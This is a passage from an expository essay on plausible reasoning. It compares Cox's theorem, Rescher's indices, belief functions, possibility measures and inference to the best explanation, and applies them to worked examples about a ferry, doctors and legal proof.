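F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z).

Multiplication satisfies this equation, and so do many other rules. But as Terenin and Draper (2015), in *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability*, explain, every continuous and strictly increasing solution on a suitable range of numbers is multiplication in disguise. We can relabel the degrees so that combining them becomes addition, then take exponentials to turn the addition into multiplication. This gives the product rule:

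P(A and B|C) = P(A|B and C) × P(B|C).

Certainty must then have the value 1, since adding something certain to a claim doesn't change its degree. The premise about denial, together with the product rule, gives the sum rule after one more relabelling:

P(A|C) + P(not-A|C) = 1.

Because of the relabelling, the robot's original numbers need not be probabilities. They could be the squares of probabilities, for example. A claim with a probability of 0.8 would then have a degree of 0.64, and its denial, with a probability of 0.2, would have a degree of 0.04. These degrees don't add up to 1, but their square roots do, and the robot would rank all claims just as a robot using probabilities would.

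Bayes' rule follows from the product rule because "A and B" is the same claim as "B and A", so we can factor its probability in either order. Anyone who accepts Cox's premises must therefore accept Pólya's patterns and, given the starting probabilities, the exact size of each change in plausibility.

### Which premises Rescher rejects

Rescher accepts the first premise at least in form, since his indices are numbers from 0 to 1. His minimum rule also satisfies the equation about routes, because the smallest of three numbers is the same however we group them. But he rejects the other three premises.

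He does not define conditional degrees of plausibility. The index of "the ferry called at the island" depends on who vouches for it, and no index measures how plausible the call would be if the ferry had run. He can assign an index to "if the ferry ran, it called", but that is a separate claim with its own sources.

The minimum is not strictly increasing. If two consistent claims have indices of 0.5 and 0.7, their conjunction has an index of 0.5, and it stays at 0.5 if the 0.7 rises to 0.9.

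A claim's index doesn't determine the index of its denial. If "the ferry ran" has an index of 0.8 based on the harbour pilot's word, its denial may have an index of 0.8 or 0.6, depending on the engineer's memory. So no rule S can calculate the denial's index from the claim's index alone.

Cox's theorem therefore doesn't show that Rescher is inconsistent. A critic has to argue for the premises Rescher rejects, and the case for them depends on what the grades are meant to measure. If they measure how far all the evidence supports a claim, it is hard to see how the engineer's testimony could leave the pilot's claim at 0.8. Jaynes explicitly requires the robot to take all the relevant evidence into account. If the grades measure only how good the best source for a claim is, the premise about denial is false, because we can't infer from this how good the best source for the denial is.

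Strict increase is harder to justify than it looks. Jaynes first states the idea informally: if A becomes more plausible, and B is as plausible given A as before, then "A and B" must not become less plausible. Taking the minimum of the two degrees in the second premise satisfies this version. Suppose we use only three grades: 0 for what our information rules out, 1 for what it guarantees and ½ for everything else. The grade of a conjunction is then always that minimum, and the grade of a denial is 1 minus the grade of the claim. Equivalent ways of calculating a grade also give the same result. But no relabelling makes these grades probabilities. Because ½ combined with ½ gives ½, the probability replacing ½ would have to equal its own square, and no number strictly between 0 and 1 does.

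So someone could use this scale without contradicting himself, but he couldn't express the difference between one coin landing heads and ten coins all landing heads, because the scale rates both as uncertain. That is a good reason not to use it for betting. It is a weaker objection if he has no information to support finer grades.

Terenin and Draper trace a different argument for probability to the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. Suppose you must name a price for a promise to pay £1 if a claim is true, and an opponent may then buy the promise from you or make you buy it from him. If you price both "the ferry ran" and "the ferry did not run" at 80p, he makes you buy both. You pay £1.60 and collect £1 whatever happened on Monday. De Finetti showed that only prices that obey the rules of probability protect you from such losses. Rescher can reply that giving a claim a plausibility index of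 0.8 does not commit you to paying 80p for the promise.

### Halpern's counterexample

Accepting Cox's premises may not commit someone to probability. Halpern's *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (2011, first version 1996) describes a system of degrees of plausibility that seems to meet all the premises but can't be relabelled as probabilities.

Halpern divides twelve possible outcomes into four groups of three and gives each outcome a weight. The weights below leave out the groups' very different scales. The last three columns give the degree of the first outcome given the first two, the degree of the first two given all three, and the degree of the first given all three.

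| Group | Weights | First given first two | First two given all three | First given all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2, 6 | 3/5 | 5/11 | 3/11 |
| 2 | 5, 6, 8 | 5/11 | 11/19 | 5/19 |
| 3 | 3, 8, 8 | 3/11 | 11/19 | 3/19 |
| 4 | 3, 2, 14 | 3/5 | 5/19 | slightly less than 3/19 |

In each row, F must turn the first two fractions into the third. Every entry is an ordinary probability except the last, which Halpern lowered slightly. We can combine 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 in two ways. If we start with the last two, we get 5/19 (row 2), and combining 3/5 with that gives slightly less than 3/19 (row 4). If we start with the first two, we get 3/11 (row 1), and combining that with 11/19 gives exactly 3/19 (row 3). The results differ, so F doesn't satisfy the equation, and no relabelling can turn it into multiplication.

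Halpern's system still satisfies the premise about routes as we stated it. That premise applies only where we can work out the degree of one claim in two ways, and the degrees 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 never occur together in a single chain among the twelve outcomes. Cox's proof needs the equation to hold for all numbers in the range, but with finitely many outcomes the premise guarantees it only for some. The system otherwise behaves well: the degrees of a claim and its denial add up to 1, and F can be smooth and strictly increasing.

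The counterexample does little damage to probability in practice. Halpern can make the change as small as he likes, and he conjectures that every system satisfying Cox's assumptions is in some sense close to a probability. He says his result is no reason to abandon probability, which has many other justifications. But it shows that Cox's premises, as usually stated, don't prove that plausibility must be probability.

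### Repairing the theorem

In *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, Halpern discusses several ways to repair the proof. The logician Jeff Paris assumed that for any three numbers between 0 and 1, some chain of claims has degrees of plausibility as close to those numbers as we like. This assumption closes the gap, but it requires infinitely many claims. Terenin and Draper point out that the theorem then doesn't apply even to a roll of two dice.

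Another repair is to assume that the equation about routes holds for all numbers. Halpern had said that Cox overlooked the need for this, but Paul Snow showed him that Cox had assumed it. The proof also needs S to satisfy two equations for all numbers, and Halpern finds one of them hard to accept as a natural requirement. This version covers finite cases, but someone interested only in the twelve outcomes may ask why F and S must satisfy these equations for numbers that never come up.

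We could also add irrelevant claims, such as the results of many tosses of a fair coin, until every chain we need is available. Or we could require F and S to be the same for every subject the robot might reason about. Halpern thinks the second idea fits Jaynes's outlook, and it seems the most natural repair. If 0.5 means the same thing for ferries and for dice, the rule for combining degrees shouldn't change with the subject. Still, Halpern notes that all the versions he knows rule out scales with finitely many grades.

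Terenin and Draper instead require the system to remain consistent if events can be repeated. This rules out Halpern's system, because if we treat outcomes from the first three groups as three separate trials, the degrees 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 do occur together, and the two routes give different degrees to the same claim. Their version is meant to cover finite cases, such as a pair of dice, as well as infinite ones.

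They also say that their premises imply strict increase, so they don't have to assume it. This seems to be a mistake, because the scale with three grades satisfies all their premises for a finite set of outcomes. On that scale, two separate uncertain events are jointly uncertain, which agrees with the minimum of ½ and ½. Their continuity premise doesn't exclude the scale, since in a finite case it requires only that a claim be at least as plausible as any claim that implies it. The proof shows that degrees must rise somewhere between impossibility and certainty, but strict increase requires F to rise everywhere. So the theorem still needs a premise that excludes the minimum. Halpern makes a related point about an example by Dubois and Prade that uses the minimum and isn't a probability. Cox excluded the minimum by assuming that F is twice differentiable.

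### Can one number express both ignorance and balance?

Critics also dispute the first premise. Suppose we know that one coin is fair, and know only that another may be heavily biased in either direction. We might give heads a probability of 0.5 for both. Critics object that this number reflects good evidence of equal chances for the first coin but a lack of evidence for the second.

Defenders of probability reply that the difference shows up in other probabilities. Suppose the second coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 90 per cent of the time or one that lands heads 10 per cent of the time. After one toss lands heads, the probability of heads on the next toss is 0.82 for that coin but still 0.5 for the fair one. A single number for each claim can therefore represent the difference, if we consider enough claims.

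This reply works if we can say how probable each bias is. Someone who knows nothing about the coin has no better reason to choose 90 and 10 per cent than 60 and 40, which would give a probability of 0.52 for a second head after the first. Similarly, if we know nothing about an object's colour, dividing the possibilities into "red" and "not red" might suggest a probability of ½ for red, while listing ten colours might suggest 1/10. Some theories therefore use an interval instead of a single number to show how much is unknown.

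Jaynes argues that the robot has to store each degree as some physical quantity, such as a voltage, and that this practically forces us to use real numbers. But a machine can store two numbers as easily as one. Jaynes also argues that theories based only on comparisons lead to the same results in the end. Halpern objects that using a single real number for each degree commits us to treating any two claims as comparable. We may be unable to say whether it is more plausible that the ferry ran last Monday or that Carneades believed his own theory, and we may not think them equally plausible either. Halpern adds that Jaynes conceded that degrees without a complete ranking might be a reasonable alternative.

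Jaynes limits the robot to claims that are definitely true or false. It can consider whether Beethoven and Berlioz ever met, but not whether Beethoven's music is of a more consistent quality than Berlioz's. The philosopher Mark Colyvan points out that Cox's theorem depends on this restriction and can fail for other kinds of logic. The theorem therefore gives no guidance about vague claims, such as that a treaty is fair, unless we first make them precise.

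### The theorem and mathematical conjectures

Cox's theorem doesn't fit Pólya's examples very well. In Terenin and Draper's version, anything true in every possible situation has a degree of 1, whatever our information is. Euler's formula for convex polyhedra is a mathematical truth, so it should have had a probability of 1 before anyone counted the faces of a cube, and no test could have made it more credible. Jaynes says that two claims must be equally plausible once someone has established that they are equivalent, even if this takes immense labour. That allows a mathematician to give a theorem a probability of 0.2 until it is proved. But he is then treating a consequence of what he already accepts as uncertain, so he doesn't satisfy the premises of Cox's theorem. Bayes' rule still describes his reasoning quite well, but Cox's argument doesn't oblige him to follow it.

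The theorem applies most clearly to someone who grades definite factual claims by all the evidence, will compare any two of them, and uses the same fine scale for every subject. That person must obey the product and sum rules, or use grades that amount to the same thing. But the rules don't provide the starting probabilities. Jaynes requires people with the same information to assign the same degrees, so he would say that the two mathematicians who ended at 0.25 and 0.8 must have known different things. Pólya could accept these rules without agreeing with Jaynes, since both mathematicians obeyed them.

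## Measures of support weaker than probability

Several theories of graded support assume less than Cox's theorem does, and some don't require every pair of claims to be comparable.

### Plausibility measures

Friedman and Halpern, in *Plausibility Measures and Default Reasoning*, propose what they think is perhaps the most general measure possible. We start with a set of possible situations and give every claim about them a value. The values need only be partly ordered, so they can be words, and some pairs may have no ranking. There are three conditions:

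1. A contradiction has the lowest value.
2. A claim that is true in every situation has the highest value.
3. If A implies B, then B is at least as plausible as A.

By the third condition, "the ferry ran and called at the island" can't be more plausible than "the ferry ran". Four well-known measures meet all three conditions. They differ in how they treat "A or B" when A and B can't both be true:

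| Measure | Values | Value of "A or B" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0 to 1 | The sum of the two values |
| Belief function | 0 to 1 | The sum or more |
| Possibility measure | 0 to 1 | The higher value |
| Ranking function | Degrees of surprise: 0, 1, 2 and so on, up to infinity | The lower degree of surprise |

If A implies B, then B is true in every situation where A is, and perhaps in others. On all four measures, adding situations never makes a claim less plausible. (For ranking functions, this means that it never makes the claim more surprising.)

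Rescher's plausibility index also meets the conditions, as long as contradictions get the value 0. The definition therefore does not settle most of the differences between the theories, including whether good support for a claim limits the support for its denial.

### Belief functions

Shafer published the theory of belief functions in 1976, building on work by Dempster. In *Probability judgement*, Shafer (2016) illustrates it with the example of a friend, Betty, who has a 0.9 chance of being reliable. She tells him that a limb has fallen on his car. Her claim is true if she is reliable, but may be true or false if she isn't. Her word therefore justifies a belief of 0.9 that a limb fell and a belief of 0 that no limb fell. The remaining 0.1 supports neither claim.

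In such cases, the belief in a claim, Bel(A), is the probability that the evidence guarantees A. The theory also defines a plausibility,

Pl(A) = 1 − Bel(not-A),

which is the probability that the evidence leaves A open. (This is a third use of "plausibility", different from Rescher's index and from Friedman and Halpern's general term.) After Betty's report, "a limb fell" has a belief of 0.9 and a plausibility of 1. The two numbers can also separate ignorance from balance. Heads has a belief and a plausibility of 0.5 if we know that a coin is fair, but a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1 if we know nothing about the coin.

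Suppose Sally, who also has a 0.9 chance of being reliable, independently says that a limb fell. The chance that neither woman is reliable is 0.01, so the belief rises to 0.99. The certainty-factor formula gives the same result, and both methods can overstate belief when witnesses share a source of error. In another of Shafer's examples, Betty and Sally both say they heard a burglar, but a dog could have misled them both. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that a dog was there, which would make both reports useless. If there was no dog, each woman is independently reliable with probability 0.9. Each report alone then justifies a belief of 0.63. Combining the two as if they were independent gives 0.86, but the correct figure is 0.7 × 0.99, or about 0.69. Shafer avoids this error by treating the presence of the dog as a separate question with its own evidence.

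Now consider the harbour pilot, rated 0.8, who says that the ferry ran, and the engineer, rated 0.6, who says that it did not. Before they spoke, there were four possibilities:

| Who is reliable | Chance beforehand | Chance after they disagree | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.48 | 0 | Impossible |
| Only the pilot | 0.32 | 0.62 | The ferry ran |
| Only the engineer | 0.12 | 0.23 | The ferry did not run |
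| Neither | 0.08 | 0.15 | Nothing |

Since the two men contradict each other, they can't both be reliable. Under Dempster's rule, we drop that possibility and divide the other three chances by their total, 0.52. "The ferry ran" now has a belief of 0.62 and a plausibility of 1 − 0.23, or 0.77.

Rescher's index would leave the two claims at 0.8 and 0.6. Bayes' rule gave a probability of 0.73, but that calculation started from even odds and treated the ratings as chances of being right. Here an unreliable witness may still be right by luck.

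Like Rescher's indices, belief functions let us tell a conflict between good sources from a lack of good information. If both men had ratings of 0.8, each claim would have a belief of 0.44. If both were drunk and had ratings of 0.1, each claim would have a belief of only 0.09. These grades, unlike Rescher's, also take the opposing testimony into account.

Dempster's rule can also combine evidence about different questions. Shafer wanted to know whether the concrete-floored or the oak-floored section of his house came first. He gave a degree of support of 0.98 to the claim that a certain partition stood on the concrete floor, and 0.80 to the claim that it was once an outside wall. Neither claim settles the question alone, but he had concluded that they could not both be true if the oak section came first. When he combined this evidence with three further items, Dempster's rule gave a belief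 of 0.98 that the concrete section came first. His Bayesian analysis gave a probability of 0.98. This agreement only modestly supports the rule, because he supplied both sets of numbers and none of the evidence conflicted.

In *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, Shafer says that we construct such numbers by comparing our evidence with standard cases, such as a witness who is reliable a known proportion of the time. Shafer's account explains what a rating of 0.8 means better than Rescher's does, but people may still disagree about which standard case the evidence resembles.

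### Zadeh's objection to discarding conflict

Theorists call the division by 0.52 "normalisation". The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh objected to it with an example that *Zadeh Example* works through. Two doctors examine a patient who has exactly one of three diseases. One doctor assigns a belief of 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour. The other assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis that both doctors consider possible, so Dempster's rule gives it a belief of 1, although both think it very unlikely.

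*An introduction to DSmT* (2009), which presents a rival rule, adds that the result doesn't depend on the small numbers. The tumour would be just as certain if each doctor had given it one chance in a million, or one in two.

Normalisation is easy to defend in the ferry case. We learn that the two men can't both be reliable, so we rule that out and rescale the other chances, as we would with any probabilities. The same reasoning applies to the doctors if we take their numbers literally. One has completely ruled out concussion and the other meningitis, so if neither can be wrong, the patient must have a tumour. On this view the fault is in the inputs. According to *Zadeh Example*, R. Haenni argued in 2005 that Zadeh's way of modelling the situation caused the surprising result.

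We can test this by allowing for a small chance that each doctor is unreliable. Martin (2010), in *Theory of belief functions*, discounts a source by multiplying its degrees by its reliability and leaving the remainder uncommitted among all the possibilities. If each doctor's reliability is 0.99, Dempster's rule gives meningitis and concussion beliefs of 0.49 each, and the tumour about 0.015. If it is 0.9, the tumour gets about 0.01. The strange result comes from treating the doctors as infallible, or very nearly so.

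*Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* objects that discounting is an ad hoc repair for a result someone dislikes. This objection is fair if we discount only after seeing the result. But we know before the examination that doctors make mistakes, so we can discount their opinions from the start.

Another way to change the model is to assume only that at least one doctor is right. *Zadeh Example* does this and gets a belief of 0.98 that the patient has meningitis or concussion, without favouring either. This assumption is sensible for the two doctors, but it would be a poor general rule. If the pilot and the engineer agreed that the ferry ran, this method would give a belief of 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48, which is less than the belief that either man's report would justify alone.

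Zadeh and Ralescu (2013), in *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, would restrict the rule instead. They picture a table with a row for each case and a column for each source, where each entry lists the possibilities that the source leaves open. We may combine two sources only if some table fits both without a contradiction in any row. The pilot and the engineer fail this test because the pilot's column has "ran" in 80 per cent of the rows and the engineer's has "did not run" in 60 per cent, so they must contradict each other in at least 40 per cent. In general, two opposing witnesses pass only if their ratings add up to 1 or less.

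This seems too strict, since we often have to weigh good witnesses who disagree. In *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, Yen (2013) describes another model of this kind, which treats the degrees as conditional. Yen argues that the restriction doesn't affect Dempster's rule in this model.

Still, Zadeh is right that the final numbers don't show the conflict. We can fix this by reporting how much we discarded, which was 0.48 for the ferry and 0.9999 for the doctors. A figure as high as 0.9999 is a good reason to suspect that one of our assumptions is wrong.

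Another problem is that Dempster's rule requires independent evidence. Wilson (2013) derives the rule from explicit assumptions in *The Assumptions Behind Dempster's Rule*, but reports the common complaint that it can be hard to know when evidence is independent, or even what "independent" means here.

### Possibility and necessity

In possibility theory, every situation has a degree of possibility from 0 to 1, and at least one situation has a degree of 1. A claim is as possible as the most possible situation in which it is true. Its necessity measures how far we can exclude its being false:

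N(A) = 1 − Poss(not-A).

Necessity is the degree of certainty used in possibilistic logic, so it obeys the minimum rule for conjunctions:

N(A and B) = min{N(A), N(B)}.

The definitions also show why necessity, unlike Rescher's index, can't support both a claim and its denial. If N(A) is above 0, then Poss(not-A) is below 1. Some situation has a possibility of 1, and A must be true in it, so Poss(A) is 1 and N(not-A) is 0.

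To apply this to the ferry, suppose the pilot's word limits the possibility that the ferry did not run to 0.2, while the engineer's limits the possibility that it ran to 0.4. Neither outcome now has a possibility of 1, which is a sign of conflict. One way to restore the scale is to divide both numbers by 0.4. That gives a possibility of 1 for "the ferry ran" and 0.5 for its denial. The table compares the results:

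| Measure | The ferry ran | The ferry did not run |
|---|---|---|
| Rescher's index | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Probability, from even odds | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Belief and plausibility | 0.62 and 0.77 | 0.23 and 0.38 |
| Necessity and possibility | 0.5 and 1 | 0 and 0.5 |

All four favour the pilot. But when the witnesses have equal ratings, the rescaled possibilities are less informative than belief functions, because both claims have a necessity of 0 whether the witnesses are two careful officers or two drunks.

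### Which measures suit rules with exceptions

Friedman and Halpern use their general definition to interpret rules such as "cephalopods usually lack external shells". The rule "if A, then usually B" holds when "A and B" is more plausible than "A and not-B", or when A is impossible.

Suppose a ranking function assigns a surprise of 0 to Nancy being a cephalopod without an external shell, 1 to her being a nautilus with one, and 2 to her being a nautilus without one. While we know only that Nancy is a cephalopod, the least surprising possibility is that she has no external shell. Once we learn that she is a nautilus, the least surprising possibility is that she has one. We therefore don't need a separate instruction to prefer the more specific rule.

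Probability works less well under this definition, because "usually" then means "more than half the time". Suppose a ferry carries both mail and passengers on 20 per cent of days, only mail on 40 per cent, and only passengers on 40 per cent. It usually carries mail and it usually carries passengers, but it doesn't usually carry both. If we learn that it is carrying mail today, as we expected, the probability that it is carrying passengers falls from 60 per cent to about 33 per cent.

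These results break two rules that many researchers regard as part of the core of default reasoning. One lets us join two default conclusions. The other lets us keep a default conclusion when we discover something we already expected. Friedman and Halpern prove that a plausibility measure satisfies the whole core if and only if it meets two further conditions. The main one concerns any three claims A, B and C, no two of which can be true together:

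If "A or B" is more plausible than C, and "A or C" is more plausible than B, then A is more plausible than "B or C".

(The other condition says that if A and B both have the lowest value, so does "A or B".) The ferry's cargo shows why probability fails. Let A be "both", B "only mail" and C "only passengers". "A or B" is more probable than C, by 0.6 to 0.4, and "A or C" is more probable than B by the same margin, but A is less probable than "B or C", by 0.2 to 0.8. Possibility measures satisfy the condition. If "A or B" is more possible than C, and "A or C" is more possible than B, then A must be more possible than B and more possible than C. A is therefore more possible than "B or C", which is only as possible as the more possible of the two.

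Because the condition lets us combine default conclusions, it leads to the lottery paradox unless we deny that a given ticket in a fair lottery will usually lose. It works for "usually" in the sense of "normally, unless something odd happens", but not for claims about odds.

### Deciding with comparisons alone

Welch uses plausibility measures to make decisions when people can rank possibilities and outcomes but can't put numbers on them. Suppose we must choose between two acts, each of which turns out well in a different state of the world. We compare how plausible the two favourable states are, then how good the two favourable outcomes are. Each comparison can go either way or be equal, which gives nine cases:

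| | Act 1 has the better outcome | Outcomes equally good | Act 2 has the better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 more plausibly succeeds | Act 1 | Act 1 | No decision |
| Equally plausible | Act 1 | Either | Act 2 |
| Act 2 more plausibly succeeds | No decision | Act 2 | Act 2 |

Welch applies this to a case from Kant. A murderer asks whether our friend is hiding in our house. If we tell the truth, the friend escapes only if the murderer doesn't believe us. If we lie, the friend escapes only if he does. Suppose we think it much more plausible that he won't believe us. Both acts have the same good outcome and the same bad one, so we should tell the truth. (If we thought he would believe us, we should lie.)

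Kant's case is simple because the two acts fail in the same way. The table leaves out what happens when an act fails, which can change the decision. Suppose one drug cures the more plausible of two diseases but kills a patient who has the other, while a second drug cures the less plausible disease and is otherwise harmless. If the cures are equally good, following the table means using the first drug, which could be a terrible mistake. The table is safe to use as it stands only when the failures are about equally bad.

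### Is it a defect to give no decision?

The method gives no decision when the act with the better outcome is less likely to succeed. Suppose failure is worth nothing, and we must choose between a 0.4 chance of £100 and a 0.6 chance of £90. On average the first is worth £40 and the second £54. If we reduce the £90 to £30, the second is worth £18. The first act has the better outcome and the lower chance of success in both versions, but the better choice is different. A method that uses only these comparisons couldn't get both right, so it is correct to give no decision.

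The limitation is nevertheless serious, because these two cases out of nine make up more than two-ninths of the decisions that trouble people. Few of us need help when one option is both safer and better, but many of us do when deciding whether to insure a house against an unlikely fire, or whether to leave a steady job for a risky one that pays more.

We can often resolve these cases with rough ratios instead of exact numbers. Suppose failure is worth nothing, and one option is at least half as likely to succeed as the other, but its success would be at least three times as good. The less likely option is then the better choice, because half of three is more than one. Welch also mentions that we could give plausibility and utility unequal weights.

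Describing plausibilities in words can do more harm than giving no decision. Welch suggests that "medium" could cover frequencies from 31 to 69 per cent. Suppose one gamble has a 31 per cent chance of paying £110 and another has a 69 per cent chance of paying £100. Both chances are "medium", so the method treats them as equal and recommends the £110 gamble. That gamble is worth about £34 on average, and the other £69. If we know the chances differ, we should rank them accordingly and accept that the method then gives no decision.

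Sometimes we can't rank two claims by plausibility. Welch lets people grade both a plausibility and their confidence in it, but there is no way to rank high confidence in a medium plausibility against medium confidence in a high one.

### What we gain and lose without numbers

*A Plea for Plausibility* defends the comparative approach because people usually can't supply the numbers that probability requires. Where comparisons settle a choice, they also settle it more securely than invented numbers would. If one act is both more likely to succeed and better when it does, and the failures are equally bad, then every set of probabilities and utilities consistent with those rankings favours it, so two people can agree on the act without agreeing on any of the numbers.

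We mainly lose the ability to add up small amounts of support or doubt. With numbers, we could work out that it took three islanders to outweigh the timetable. If we know only that the timetable is more reliable than each islander, we can't say how many islanders it would take, or whether any number would be enough.

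## Plausible explanations and plausible stories

We often have to choose between explanations that we can compare but can't assign probabilities to. The policeman outside the jeweller's shop may have no idea how probable a burglary is, but he can see that a burglary explains the mask, the window and the bag better than a masquerade party does. Accepting the explanation that does best in such a comparison is called inference to the best explanation, a term the philosopher Gilbert Harman introduced in 1965. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers agree that people often reason this way in science and everyday life, but they disagree about the exact form of the inference and whether it is justified.

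### Explanations, presumptions and appearances

Walton gives the inference this form:

1. F is a set of facts.
2. E is a satisfactory explanation of F.
3. No other explanation given so far is as satisfactory as E.
4. So E is plausible as a hypothesis.

John and Susan Josephson, whose account Walton builds on, draw the stronger conclusion that the best explanation is probably true, and Harman concluded that it is true. Mackonis (2011), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, contrasts both views with what the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce meant by abduction, which he named. For Peirce, if a hypothesis would make a surprising fact unsurprising, we have a reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. When he landed at a Turkish port, he saw a man on horseback under a canopy held by four horsemen. He guessed that the man was the governor of the province, since he could think of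 nobody else who would receive such an honour.

Walton treats abductive arguments as plausible arguments that depend on an explanation. Bear tracks in the snow make it plausible that a bear passed by, because a bear would explain the tracks. Other plausible arguments do not depend on an explanation. If a doctor says that a patient has measles, it is plausible that the patient does, but Walton finds it awkward to call the measles the best explanation of what the doctor said.

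A presumption needn't rest on an explanation either. In one of Walton's examples, courts presume that a missing person is dead after a fixed number of years so they can settle the estate. Death need not be the best explanation of the absence. The person may, for example, have had large debts and a good reason to disappear.

It is also unclear what makes one explanation better than another. Mackonis lists consistency with what we already know, the range of facts explained, depth and simplicity, and points out that these criteria may favour different explanations. A conspiracy theory might account for every odd detail of a case but require twenty people to keep a secret. There is no agreed way to decide how much simplicity to give up to explain one more detail.

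### The best of a bad lot

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen objected that the best explanation we have may be the best of a bad lot. In *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference*, Ladyman, Douven and colleagues (1997) point out that we can choose only among the explanations we have thought of. Even if the best of all possible explanations were always true, we would need a further premise to conclude that the best one on our list is true.

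Suppose a detective has three suspects, whose chances of being guilty are 20, 10 and 5 per cent. The first is twice as likely to be guilty as the second. But there is a 65 per cent chance that the culprit is someone the detective hasn't thought of, so arresting the first suspect would probably be a mistake.

Schupbach (2014), in *Is the Bad Lot Objection Just Misguided?*, replies that if this were a serious problem for inference to the best explanation, it would be one for every form of inference. He has a point, since we don't blame deductive logic when someone reasons validly from false premises. But a careful deductive reasoner can see which premises need checking. Walton's three premises don't include the claim that the true explanation is on the list, so someone could check all three and still overlook that assumption. Dellsén, in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, argues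 that the leading attempts to dismiss the objection fail, and that defenders should reformulate the inference instead.

Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, does this by restricting when we may use it. We must first have certain justified beliefs about the set of all easily available explanations, so the inference comes fairly late in an inquiry. The detective with three suspects would have to keep looking. If she learned that only five people had a key to the room, and she had investigated all five, she could reasonably name the best suspect.

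This seems the right kind of reply, though it helps more in some subjects than in others, since we can list the people who had a key but not every possible theory of matter. The objection is also much weaker against Walton's version of the inference, because a hypothesis can be worth investigating even if it is probably false. One of his critical questions for such arguments is how thorough the search for explanations has been.

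### Comparing explanations in court

The plaintiff in a civil trial usually has to prove her case by a "preponderance of the evidence". Legal probabilists take this to mean that her claim must have a probability above 0.5. The legal scholars Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo argue instead that judges and jurors compare the two sides' explanations of the evidence and should find for the side with the better one. They call this relative plausibility. For a criminal conviction, Allen and Pardo require a plausible explanation that involves guilt and no plausible explanation that involves innocence.

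Much of the debate concerns claims with several parts. Suppose a passenger falls on a ferry and sues the company. She has to prove that the crew was careless and that the fall caused her back injury. Suppose each of these elements has a probability of 0.7 and the two are independent. There are four possibilities:

| | The fall caused the injury | Something else caused it |
|---|---|---|
| The crew was careless | 0.49 | 0.21 |
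| The crew was not careless | 0.21 | 0.09 |

She has proved each element to the required standard, but the probability that both are true is only 0.49. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism*, common law arguably holds that someone who has proved every element has proved the whole claim. If so, the probability threshold gives the wrong result. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen raised this problem in 1977.

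Schwartz and Sober, a legal scholar and a philosopher, hold that relative plausibility does not avoid the conjunction problem, and the passenger's case suggests that they are right. If the company says that the crew was careful and that the passenger already had a bad back, her account has a probability of 0.49 and the company's has 0.09, so she wins. But the company could instead say only that at least one of her two claims is false, which has a probability of 0.51. If that counts as an explanation, she loses and the problem remains. If it doesn't, she wins even though her account is more likely false than true.

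### The probabilists' answers

The statistician Philip Dawid proposed using the likelihood ratio, the number by which evidence multiplies the odds on a claim, to measure how strongly the evidence supports the claim. If each of the passenger's elements started at even odds, the evidence for each has a ratio of about 2.3. The ratio for the two together is about 2.9, so the whole claim has more support than either part.

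The combined ratio can be lower than one of the separate ratios. If the evidence had raised one element from even odds to 0.99 and the other to 0.6, the separate ratios would be 99 and 1.5, and the combined ratio would be about 4.4. It still can't fall below the lower of the two, provided that the evidence for each element depends only on that element. So if both separate ratios pass a fixed threshold, the combined ratio does too. But a likelihood ratio doesn't measure how probable a claim is. The passenger's claim has a ratio of 2.9 but a probability of only 0.49, because it started at 0.25.

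Edward Cheng, a legal scholar, would keep the probabilities but compare her claim with each alternative separately. Her claim, at 0.49, easily beats the alternatives, at 0.21, 0.21 and 0.09. Rafal Urbaniak objects that the alternatives together may be more probable than the claim, as they are here. Cheng's rule therefore has the same difficulty as relative plausibility.

The simplest answer is to assess the whole claim on all the evidence and accept that the passenger loses. Brian Hedden and Mark Colyvan defend this holistic approach for probabilists, and Allen and Pardo also favour judging the case as a whole. If a mistaken verdict for either side is equally bad, a threshold of 0.5 for the whole claim minimises expected mistakes. In 100 cases like the passenger's, a court would expect to be wrong 51 times if it always found for the plaintiff and 49 times if it always found for the defendant.

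The figures are so close that it is easy to see why Schwartz and Sober, in *The Conjunction Problem*, think the paradox has little or no practical importance. Wittlin, in *Common problems of plausibility and probabilism*, finds that it affects both theories but doesn't seriously threaten the accuracy of verdicts. It would matter more in a case with four independent elements, each with a probability of 0.7, because the whole claim would then have a probability of only 0.24. But the elements of a real case are rarely independent. If both of the passenger's elements depended entirely on whether she was telling the truth, they would be true or false together, and the probability that both were true would be 0.7.

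Lazic (2026), in *Relative plausibility versus probabilism*, argues that the two theories are compatible because they describe legal proof at different levels. Relative plausibility describes the task, which is to compare explanations in light of the evidence. A model of the case of Sally Clark, an English mother convicted of murdering her two baby sons, shows how the two theories can work together. Norman Fenton and Martin Neil used probabilities to compare murder with sudden infant death syndrome as explanations of each death. In their model, the trial evidence raised the probability of guilt from about 0.08 to 0.70. Evidence of disease in one son, which had come to light by the time of her appeal, lowered it to less than 0.005.

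However, the theories still compete when they recommend different verdicts, as they may for the passenger. In *Relative Plausibility and its Critics* (2018), Pardo and Allen argue that relative plausibility explains legal proof better than all its rivals. The commentary *The case for relative plausibility theory* calls it the most valid, though sketchy, description of how ordinary jurors reason, but a less satisfying account of how they should reason. The second point matters because we can't conclude from how jurors do reason that the passenger ought to win.

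### Evidence in story order

Much of the evidence about how jurors reason comes from the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie. In their story model, jurors arrange the evidence into a story of what happened, then choose the verdict that best matches it. In an early study, they asked people to watch a filmed murder trial and explain their decisions. People who chose different verdicts told different stories. They had inferred nearly half the events in these stories rather than taking them from the testimony, often to supply someone's motives or intentions.

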